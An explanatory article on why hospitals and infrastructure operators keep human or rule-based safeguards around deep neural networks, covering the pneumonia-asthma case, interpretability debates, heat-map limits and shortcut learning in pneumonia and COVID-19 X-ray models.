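# Why hospitals and infrastructure operators rarely rely on deep neural networks alone

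## What does it mean to rely on a neural network alone?

Relying on a deep neural network alone means letting its output take effect when no human, rule or second system can stop or correct it. A deep neural network is a model made of many layers of simple numerical units, with millions or more settings that a computer learns from data instead of a programmer writing them by hand. Hospitals use these networks to find tumours on scans and irregular rhythms in heart recordings. Companies that run data centres, which house the servers behind websites and cloud services, use them to predict equipment faults and adjust cooling. Both usually keep a safeguard that can catch a mistake, such as a doctor who looks at the same scan, a fixed limit on what the network may change, or an older controller that can take over. Relying on the network alone is rare where a mistake could injure a patient or take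 down a service.

### How the models work

Each unit in a neural network multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result goes to units in the next layer. In a network that analyzes chest X-rays, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels, and the last layer produces a number between 0 and 1 that the designers treat as the probability of disease.

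The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a program feeds in an example with a known label, such as an X-ray that radiologists have marked as showing pneumonia, and measures how far the output lies from the label. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts every weight accordingly:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

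The program repeats this many times over the whole collection of examples. Nobody describes pneumonia to the network. Any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label can end up in the weights, whether or not a doctor would recognise it as a sign of disease.

A model with millions of weights can memorise its training examples, so developers test the finished model on cases held back from training. This guards against memorising, but the held-back cases usually come from the same hospital as the training data. External validation is a harder test that uses data from sites that supplied none of the training data. It matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use.

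Two simpler kinds of model also learn from data, and both often compete with neural networks for the same jobs. Logistic regression multiplies each factor by one weight, adds everything up to a total z, and converts the total to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A short logistic regression is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read and check the whole calculation. If the weight for "over 65" is 0.7, being over 65 multiplies the odds of the outcome by e^0.7, or about 2, with the other factors held constant. A doctor can look through the weights and dispute any of them.

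Gradient-boosted trees are harder to read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions ("Has this disk reported more than five read errors?") that ends in a number. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. Hardly anyone can follow the sum of several hundred trees, even though each one is easy to follow by itself. Engineers can still fairly easily tell which inputs matter most, and the trees train quickly on ordinary tables of data. With both of these simpler models, people generally have to choose the table's columns first. A deep neural network can start from raw pixels or a raw heart trace, which explains much of its appeal in radiology.

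### How testers score them

A model produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes performance across all thresholds instead of at one. It is the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

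A doctor with a flagged patient needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are ill. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are well. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, both depend on how common the illness is.

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 people of whom 10 are ill. The test flags 9 of the 10 ill people and misses 1. It also flags 10% of the 990 healthy people, which makes 99 false alarms. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are right, a positive predictive value of about 8%. The general formula is:

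positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 200 of the 1,000 people were ill, the same test would give 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of alarms would be right. In the first clinic, 891 of the 892 people without an alarm are healthy, but that share is only slightly higher than the 99% of all those tested who were healthy to begin with.

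A specialist who re-examines 108 flagged people can find the 9 who need treatment, but a system that treated everyone it flagged would treat 99 people for an illness they do not have. Similarly, if 10 of 1,000 servers are about to fail and a model with the same scores predicts which, the operator will act on 99 sound servers to catch 9 failing ones. That may be acceptable if the operator only has to move virtual machines (VMs), the simulated computers that cloud customers rent, to another server with little disruption, but not if it has to shut the servers down. How far anyone can rely on a model therefore depends on how much harm its mistakes do as well as how often it makes them.

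### Degrees of reliance

Hospitals and infrastructure operators can use a model in several ways without relying on it alone. These arrangements apply to every kind of model, and some of the data-centre software in the examples uses something simpler than a neural network.

In an advisory role, the software makes a suggestion and a person decides. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an analysis of European data-protection law, gives the example of a tool that classifies a skin lesion as benign or malignant while the health professional also looks at the original image. In a data centre, predictive maintenance software warns that a fan is wearing out and a technician chooses what to do. Software used as a second reader checks the same material as a person or an existing system and points out what the other may have missed. Software that marks suspected polyps during a colonoscopy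 works this way, as do programs that search sensor readings for odd patterns alongside a data centre's ordinary alarms.

Sorting gives the software more influence, because it affects which cases people see first, or see at all. Triage software moves scans with a suspected stroke up the radiologist's queue, and cloud operators rank disks by risk of failure so that staff attend to the worst ones first. Ranking errors are easy to overlook, since nobody complains about a scan that stays at the end of the queue.

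When a neural network acts with a fallback, its output takes effect automatically, but a simpler rule, an ordinary controller or a person takes over if the network is unsure, unavailable or outside its set limits. ChestLink, which has European approval to report normal chest X-rays automatically, leaves the other X-rays to radiologists. Google has let neural networks adjust data-centre cooling, with the conventional control system ready to take over.

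The usual medical example of relying on a neural network alone is LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. According to *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies*, it was the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnostic decision without a physician's interpretation. A clear data-centre example is hard to find, because operators who let a model change settings tend to limit the changes it can make.

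Reliance is more accurately judged for each output than for a whole product. LumineticsCore's positive results send patients to an eye specialist who can correct a mistake, but no one checks its negative results. Similarly, no radiologist checks the X-rays that ChestLink reports as normal, so a patient whose tumour it missed would have no fallback.

Automatic action is not new to medicine either. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* contrasts products like these with insulin pumps, which can adjust a patient's dose by relatively simple rules that engineers wrote in advance. Patients already trust their lives to such pumps. The AI products differ in using a learned model, whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

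Regulators and researchers have drawn up their own scales. Bitterman and colleagues adapted the levels for self-driving cars into five degrees of medical automation, from presenting data to full automation. *When Doctors and AI Interact* objects that it is hard to call an algorithm autonomous when its instructions depend on the many people who helped to define them. This objection is persuasive about who should take the blame, but less so about whether anyone can intercept a wrong output before it reaches the patient.

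The FDA added a second dimension in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. One axis has four levels: information that doesn't direct any action, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is the harm a wrong output could cause. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example that software that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would pose less risk than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. The FDA is also considering a higher risk rating for measurements and laboratory tests, since users often cannot verify them independently.

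The FDA published the paper to gather comments, and it sets no policy. According to an alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency has not yet specified how much scrutiny each combination of autonomy and harm would bring. The paper covers only generative AI, which composes open-ended text or other content. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

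### How common the technology is

Older, narrower AI is common in medicine. In February 2026, Reuters counted at least 1,357 FDA-authorised devices that use AI, double the number authorised through 2022. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) found 1,614 entries in the FDA's list as updated on 4 September 2026, which included decisions up to the end of June. The FDA authorised 18 such devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries.

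New versions of a product can appear on the list as separate entries, and Alshahrani estimates that it contains 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are imaging systems, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, that include some AI function. The list doesn't give the type of model, so it can't be used to count the devices that contain a deep neural network. Its two oldest entries, from 1995, used pattern-matching software to screen for cervical cancer. The list records which devices were authorized for sale, but not how many hospitals bought them.

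Most of this software assists a person. An FDA notice on radiology software lists "computer-assisted detection", "computer-assisted diagnostic" and "triage and notification" products, names which imply that a person uses the output. Hospitals are cautious about using such software without that person.

Data-centre operators are also warier of letting AI control equipment than of using it for analysis. IEEE Spectrum reported that in a survey of more than 600 operators by Uptime Institute, a firm that inspects and rates data centres, one in three would trust AI to control equipment, and only 14% would trust it to change equipment configurations, even after training on years of historical data. Techstrong IT (2026) reported that in the institute's 2026 survey, 52% of operators believed that AI improves efficiency, down from 58% a year earlier, and 40% believed that it reduces human error, down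 11 points. Operators were most comfortable with predictive maintenance and analytics. These figures reflect opinions about AI in general and do not show how often automated controllers have failed.

### Safety, assurance and accountability

People who hesitate to remove the human or the backup rule have three different worries that are easy to confuse. Safety is whether the system fails, assurance is whether anyone can show with evidence and argument that it is safe enough for a stated use, and accountability is who answers for the harm if it fails. A network could be safe without anyone being able to demonstrate it, and a patient injured by a well-tested network could still have nobody to hold responsible.

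Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, Reuters reported. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This is a reason for concern but weak evidence about neural networks in particular, because a manufacturer may recall a device for a fault unrelated to its AI model.

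In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. He could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The lack of such a trial is a serious omission for software that would replace a doctor's judgement, though unremarkable for a scanner with a noise-reduction feature. Monitoring after sale does not yet make up for the lack of trials. When the FDA hired the non-profit ECRI (2026) to track the devices' performance in hospitals, an ECRI vice president said that hospitals lacked a consistent way to know whether their AI tools were performing as intended. In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology software from review before sale,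 citing the limits of such monitoring, variable performance and the risk of false results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

When software only advises, accountability is fairly settled. Most legal experts consider the health professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, and a doctor who negligently follows a bad recommendation can face a malpractice claim much as if she had misread a test herself. When a hospital relies on the software alone, no doctor made the decision, so the claim would have to be against the manufacturer, the hospital that installed the software, or whoever chose to let it run unattended.

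## Why was a more accurate neural network rejected for pneumonia patients?

In the mid-1990s, a large US research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. The project's neural networks scored best, but the researchers considered them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. Another model in the project had wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and the networks had almost certainly learned it too. The researchers knew how to correct that mistake, but they were worried because they could not inspect a network to find out whether it contained others.

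### The patients and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s. Clinical experts chose 46 of the more than 250 items in the database because they might affect survival, such as age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom about 11% died.

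The aim was to find patients who could safely stay at home, so the researchers took the patients each model predicted would survive and counted how many had died. They varied the size of this group from 10% to 60% of all patients. When it included about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those in it had died, whichever model was used. Across the whole range, the models' error rates differed by no more than one percentage point. The researchers estimated that they would need at least 27,000 test patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any other model.

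On this measure, the neural network was not clearly better than logistic regression. The claim that it was more accurate comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Caruana had also worked on the 1997 study. The paper reports that on one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

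Both papers can be right, because they used different measures. AUC measures how well a model ranks all the patients by risk, including very ill ones whom any doctor would admit, while the 1997 measure covered only the patients a model rated as low-risk. The papers may also describe different networks. Caruana and colleagues refer to networks that learned several prediction tasks at once, whereas the one in the 1997 paper had a single output. That network was not deep, with only one hidden layer of 8 units and about 600 weights, although writers often cite the case in arguments about deep learning. It resembled today's networks in that nobody could tell from its weights how it made its predictions.

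### How asthma came to look protective

Another of the project's models, made up of if-then rules, included a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often than pneumonia patients in general because, according to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. The models' data included each patient's condition on admission and whether the patient died, but not the treatment in between.

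The following invented numbers show how this can mislead a model.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Care they received | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
| Deaths in the records | 40 (4%) | 800 (8%) |
| Deaths if all had stayed at home | 200 (20%) | 1,000 (10%) |

A model can learn only from the first three rows, and without the second row it cannot connect the low death rate to intensive care. A logistic regression with asthma as its only factor would give asthma a weight of about −0.7, which halves the odds of death. If a hospital then sent home everyone whose predicted risk was below 5%, all 1,000 asthmatic patients would go home and 200 of them would die, instead of 40. The other patients would stay in hospital, although they would be half as likely as the asthmatic patients to die at home.

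Testing the model on held-back patients would not reveal the problem. The asthmatic patients in the test data received intensive care too, so the prediction of 4% would look accurate. Testing it on patients from other hospitals would not help if those hospitals also gave asthmatic patients intensive care. The prediction becomes wrong only when someone changes the treatment because of it.

Two different probabilities are involved:

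P(death | patient's condition, usual hospital care)

P(death | patient's condition, sent home)

Hospital records show patients' risk of death when treated in hospital, but a tool that decides whom to admit needs to estimate their risk if treated at home. Cooper and colleagues recognised this gap and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. That assumption fails for asthmatic patients.

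The researchers also explained why better data would be hard to collect. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would give the right comparison, but it would be unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. The researchers planned to add records of patients treated at home, but these help only partly, since doctors tend to send home people who look well. Recording who received intensive care would help only if some asthmatic patients had gone without it.

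The asthma prediction was correct as a forecast of who would die under the usual care, and a hospital could use it to find patients for whom that care is not enough. The danger was in using it to decide who could go without the usual care.

### Why the researchers chose logistic regression

Caruana and colleagues report that logistic regression had learned the same pattern but was easy to correct, by changing the weight for asthma from negative to positive or setting it to zero. The neural network could also be corrected, for example by removing asthma from its inputs or retraining it without asthmatic patients.

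These corrections would fix only a mistake the researchers already knew about. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. A network could have learned to recommend sending them home without anyone knowing. The project was considering a clinical trial, where a hidden mistake of this kind could have killed someone. The researchers decided to go ahead only with models they could read, even if those models had a lower AUC.

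Nobody showed that the network was more dangerous than logistic regression. Because the weaker rule-based model had learned the asthma pattern, Caruana and colleagues infer that the network had too. The account of the decision was written about two decades after it. The 1997 paper lists asthma among the inputs but does not mention the rule. It does describe the difficulty of inspecting a trained network, or of adding medical knowledge to one, as a weakness. The project's researchers still valued accuracy. Cooper (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, argued for seeking the highest possible predictive performance.

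### A readable model of the same patients

By 2015, the choice between accuracy and readability was less stark. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Logistic regression gives each factor a single weight, while this model uses many small decision trees to fit each factor with a curve that can take any shape. The curve for age is flat until about 50 and rises steeply from the late 60s. The model also includes ten pairs of factors, such as age and cancer, whose joint effects are shown as coloured grids. A doctor can look at each of the model's 56 contributions on a graph.

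The researchers compared its AUC with other models' AUCs on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single factors only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
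| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable additive model was the most accurate on pneumonia and about as accurate as boosted trees on the second task. The comparison does not include a neural network, but the old network's lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at roughly 0.86, close to the additive model.

The graphs showed the asthma pattern immediately. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph had no patients between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the database recorded normal values as zero. It also recorded missing values as zero, so a model could not distinguish a normal result from a test that nobody had done.

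An expert can delete a misleading contribution or redraw its graph. Deleting it doesn't distort the average prediction, because each contribution averages zero across the training patients, but it may not fully correct the error. In the invented example, the right weight for a decision to send patients home would be about +0.8, so a weight of zero would still understate the danger. The expert has to supply the correct value from medical knowledge, because the records don't contain it.

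The AUC scores are for the model before any such repair. Repairing the model would make it safer to use but would probably lower its score slightly on the same records, because asthma does predict survival in them. A hospital that chose its model by test score alone would therefore choose the more dangerous version.

Readability also has limits. The model for the second task had 4,456 contributions, too many for anyone to check in full, so the researchers showed only the six largest for each of three patients. They also warned that the graphs show correlations, and that adding or removing a factor can change their shapes.

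In a later talk, Caruana (2017) argued that a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, would not be safe to use unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

### Should high-stakes models be readable?

Rudin (2018) turned this caution into a general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She disputes the common belief that black boxes are necessarily more accurate, arguing that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data form a table of meaningful columns.

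Rudin also argues that readable models can be more accurate because they help people find mistakes in the data. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, but studying the results and correcting the data led to significant improvements. The best predictors were simple models. Cloud engineers have a similar reason to prefer simpler models, which are easier to debug.

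Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing time and expertise to build, and that companies can earn more by selling a secret formula. She therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The pneumonia researchers were stricter than Rudin's rule. The rule might have allowed the network on the dataset where its AUC was 0.86, because logistic regression, the readable alternative, was much less accurate at 0.77. The rule would also restrict fewer products in radiology, which accounts for most authorised AI devices. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved image analysis, although she argues that designers can build some interpretability into those networks.

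Opponents reply that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials proved them wrong. If a hospital turns down an accurate model because nobody can explain it, some patients may miss a diagnosis the model would have made. On this view, the hospital should ask for proof that a model works and use it only for the task on which it succeeded.

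This argument supports running trials more strongly than it supports trusting test scores. A drug trial gives people the drug and records what happens to them. The pneumonia networks' scores came from patients whose treatment the networks had not influenced, so they could not show what would happen if doctors followed the networks' advice. A trial could have shown this, and Cooper and colleagues proposed one in which some doctors would have the tool and others would not. But if the tool had sent asthmatic patients home, researchers might have discovered the mistake through those patients' deaths. Researchers were able to find it by reading the rule, which put no one at risk.

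Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy. Developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial, which saves time and money and protects patients. They also question the comparison with drugs, pointing out that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because the operator needs to know how the machine can go wrong. They think the need for explanation varies by tool. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may need no explanation, while software that predicts complications may need one so that doctors can judge its reasons.

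Finding errors in a readable model still depends on what the reader knows. The asthma rule stood out because doctors knew it was wrong, whereas the chest-pain pattern was only suspicious. An expert could easily miss a harmful pattern that agrees with medical opinion, which is a good reason to run a trial even when the model is readable.

### Can a second program explain the network?

Many developers keep the neural network and add a program that explains its outputs afterwards. For scans, the explanation is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the result. For data in tables, it may be a list of the factors that raised or lowered the predicted risk.

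Rudin objects that such explanations cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation reproduced the network's whole calculation, people could use the explanation instead of the network. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while using different factors from the model. Because asthma and wheezing often occur together, a program might report that wheezing lowered a pneumonia patient's predicted risk when the network had used asthma. If a doctor then removed wheezing from the inputs, the network would still treat asthma as a sign of lower risk.

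Another weakness of heat maps is that they show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the map of the evidence for a flute.

Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study that compared seven widely used heat map methods with human experts at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that the heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease, and that some clinics already use them for quality assurance.

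This result is a good reason not to use a heat map to locate disease, but it is weaker evidence about whether the maps faithfully show what the network used. If a network recognised a patient's illness from a shortcut at the edge of the image, a faithful map would highlight the edge and score badly. Faithfulness is much harder to test, because researchers have no independent record of what the network used. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no straightforward way to measure how good an explanation is, and that different methods can give inconsistent explanations.

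An unreliable explanation may be worse than none if it makes a doctor more confident. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and they favour thorough validation instead. They do see some use for explanations, and in a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using them to audit AI systems for flaws and biases.

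Cinà and colleagues accept much of this for images. A doctor who sees a kidney highlighted on a scan cannot know whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. They are more hopeful about medical records, where each input, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning. If a faithful explanation indicates that the software treated a worrying blood result as harmless, the doctor has a reason to disregard its advice about that patient. Even so, they recommend a simple, readable model whenever possible.

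## Why do networks that read scans well in one hospital fail in another?

A network can fail at a new hospital because it learned to rely on features specific to the first hospital's machines, patients or working habits. Such a feature, called a shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. One example is the metal letter that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right on an X-ray. Researchers documented these failures in pneumonia networks in 2018 and in COVID-19 networks in 2020. Tests from 2025 and 2026 showed related weaknesses in newer models, although some networks now lose little accuracy at a new hospital.

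### How a network learns a shortcut

A network learns any pattern that helps predict the label, so it can rely on a pattern made by the scanner as much as on one made by infected lung tissue. It may even rely more on the scanner's pattern, which is often easier to detect. Pneumonia appears as a faint cloudiness with no fixed shape, while a marker looks much the same on every image.

Hospital staff use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. A network can therefore score well at detecting pneumonia by recognising which X-rays came from a portable machine. Test images held back from the same hospital contain the same link, so the shortcut works on them too. At a hospital that uses portable machines for other kinds of patient, the link is weaker and the network makes more mistakes.

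The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records also came from how hospitals worked, but those models had an input named "asthma" that doctors could question. A typical network receives an X-ray as about 50,000 brightness values, and no single value records whether the image came from a portable machine.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how well networks that detect pneumonia work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

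| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | X-rays labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. All three had the same design, called DenseNet-121, with about 7 million weights. The researchers kept the Indiana images for testing. The networks had the following AUCs:

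| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did significantly worse on the other hospital's scans than on their own. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a sizeable drop. The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai scans fell significantly, from 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined test images to 0.815 at Indiana.

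The 0.931 is suspicious because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The AUC is the share of pairs of one case and one non-case in which the network ranks the case higher. In the combined test, many of those pairs contain one X-ray from each hospital, and a network can rank most of these mixed pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

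The prevalences show how much this is worth. Take a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray. The combined test had 8,388 X-rays from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the prevalences in the first table, about 92% of the cases would come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the non-cases from NIH. The possible pairs are then:

| Source of the case | Source of the non-case | Share of pairs | Credit towards the AUC |
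|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | 1 (right order) |
| Same hospital for both | Same hospital for both | 25% | ½ (tie) |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | 0 (wrong order) |

AUC ≈ (0.73 × 1) + (0.25 × ½) + (0.02 × 0) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tried this rule and measured an AUC of 0.861. Although the rule cannot detect pneumonia, its AUC was higher than either single-hospital network achieved on patients from its own hospital.

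The researchers trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The metal markers were strong clues, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

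Shortcuts also existed within one hospital. Another network identified, without error, whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department, so even a network built for Mount Sinai alone could have improved its predictions by recognising the department.

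A network that can recognise which hospital a scan came from may not use that ability when it predicts pneumonia. To check, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on test patients from both hospitals combined and 0.732 on patients from Indiana, an outside hospital. When the shares were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the combined score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. A developer who chose the network with the higher combined score would have picked the one that did worse at Indiana.

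This experiment is better evidence of shortcut learning than the drops in performance between the original hospitals, which may have other causes. Mount Sinai's positive labels included cases where a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Most of its X-rays came from inpatients who were too unstable to move, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients.

### COVID-19 networks that recognised the source

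In 2020, developers had plenty of old chest X-rays but few from people with COVID-19. Many took their positive images from scientific articles and websites and their negative images from an existing archive such as NIH's. Because no source supplied both, a rule that recognised an image's source would separate cases from non-cases perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images and NIH's 112,120 negative ones. They built a second from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from one. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. In a later thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) reports that the AUC fell when networks were tested on the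 dataset they had not been trained on, from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the networks lost 47% to 60% of their advantage over guessing.

The researchers also fitted a simpler model, a logistic regression, to features that a ready-made network had extracted from the images, and its performance dropped about as much. Choosing a simpler final model therefore doesn't solve the problem when the images themselves contain the shortcut. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray.

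DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of the X-rays the networks used. Some highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. Heat maps can mislead, so they also tested the suspected shortcuts by editing X-rays. When they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the positive one. No more than four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners multiplied the estimated odds by about 700.

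These are single examples, but they show that the shortcuts could determine the result. The networks probably also used some real signs of disease. When the researchers trained another program to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the markers but also added cloudiness to the lungs. But the researchers concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

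Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers from 2020 on machine-learning models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They reviewed the 62 that passed their quality checks, and none described a model of potential clinical use. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, a later literature review, lists the reasons as datasets that were too small or too mixed, poor integration of data and insufficient validation. VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* adds that some developers used "Frankenstein" datasets, which combined other datasets and contained duplicate images. If copies of one X-ray end up in both the training and test sets, a network can do well on the test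 by memorizing images.

The review gives strong reason to doubt the published test scores, but it does not show that patients were harmed. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School that these models were probably used rarely or never in clinical care, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals worry about liability. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research.

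### Beer, ink and tumour genes

Researchers trained networks to predict things from knee X-rays that can't be seen in a knee, such as whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The networks were surprisingly accurate, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. They used clues such as differences between clinics and X-ray machines. If one clinic's patients drink less beer than another's, a network can beat chance by recognising the clinic's equipment. The researchers had little success removing these clues. When they prevented a network from using one, it learned another that it had not used before. One network could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

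Doctors' marks can also mislead a network. Surgeons sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with a violet dye, so the ink may appear more often in photographs of cancers. DeGrave describes an experiment on skin-cancer software approved for sale in Europe. Researchers photographed moles before and after applying the dye to the patient's skin and compared the software's outputs. The software relied partly on the ink. Because the mole was the same in both photographs, the test isolated the ink's effect better than comparing different patients could.

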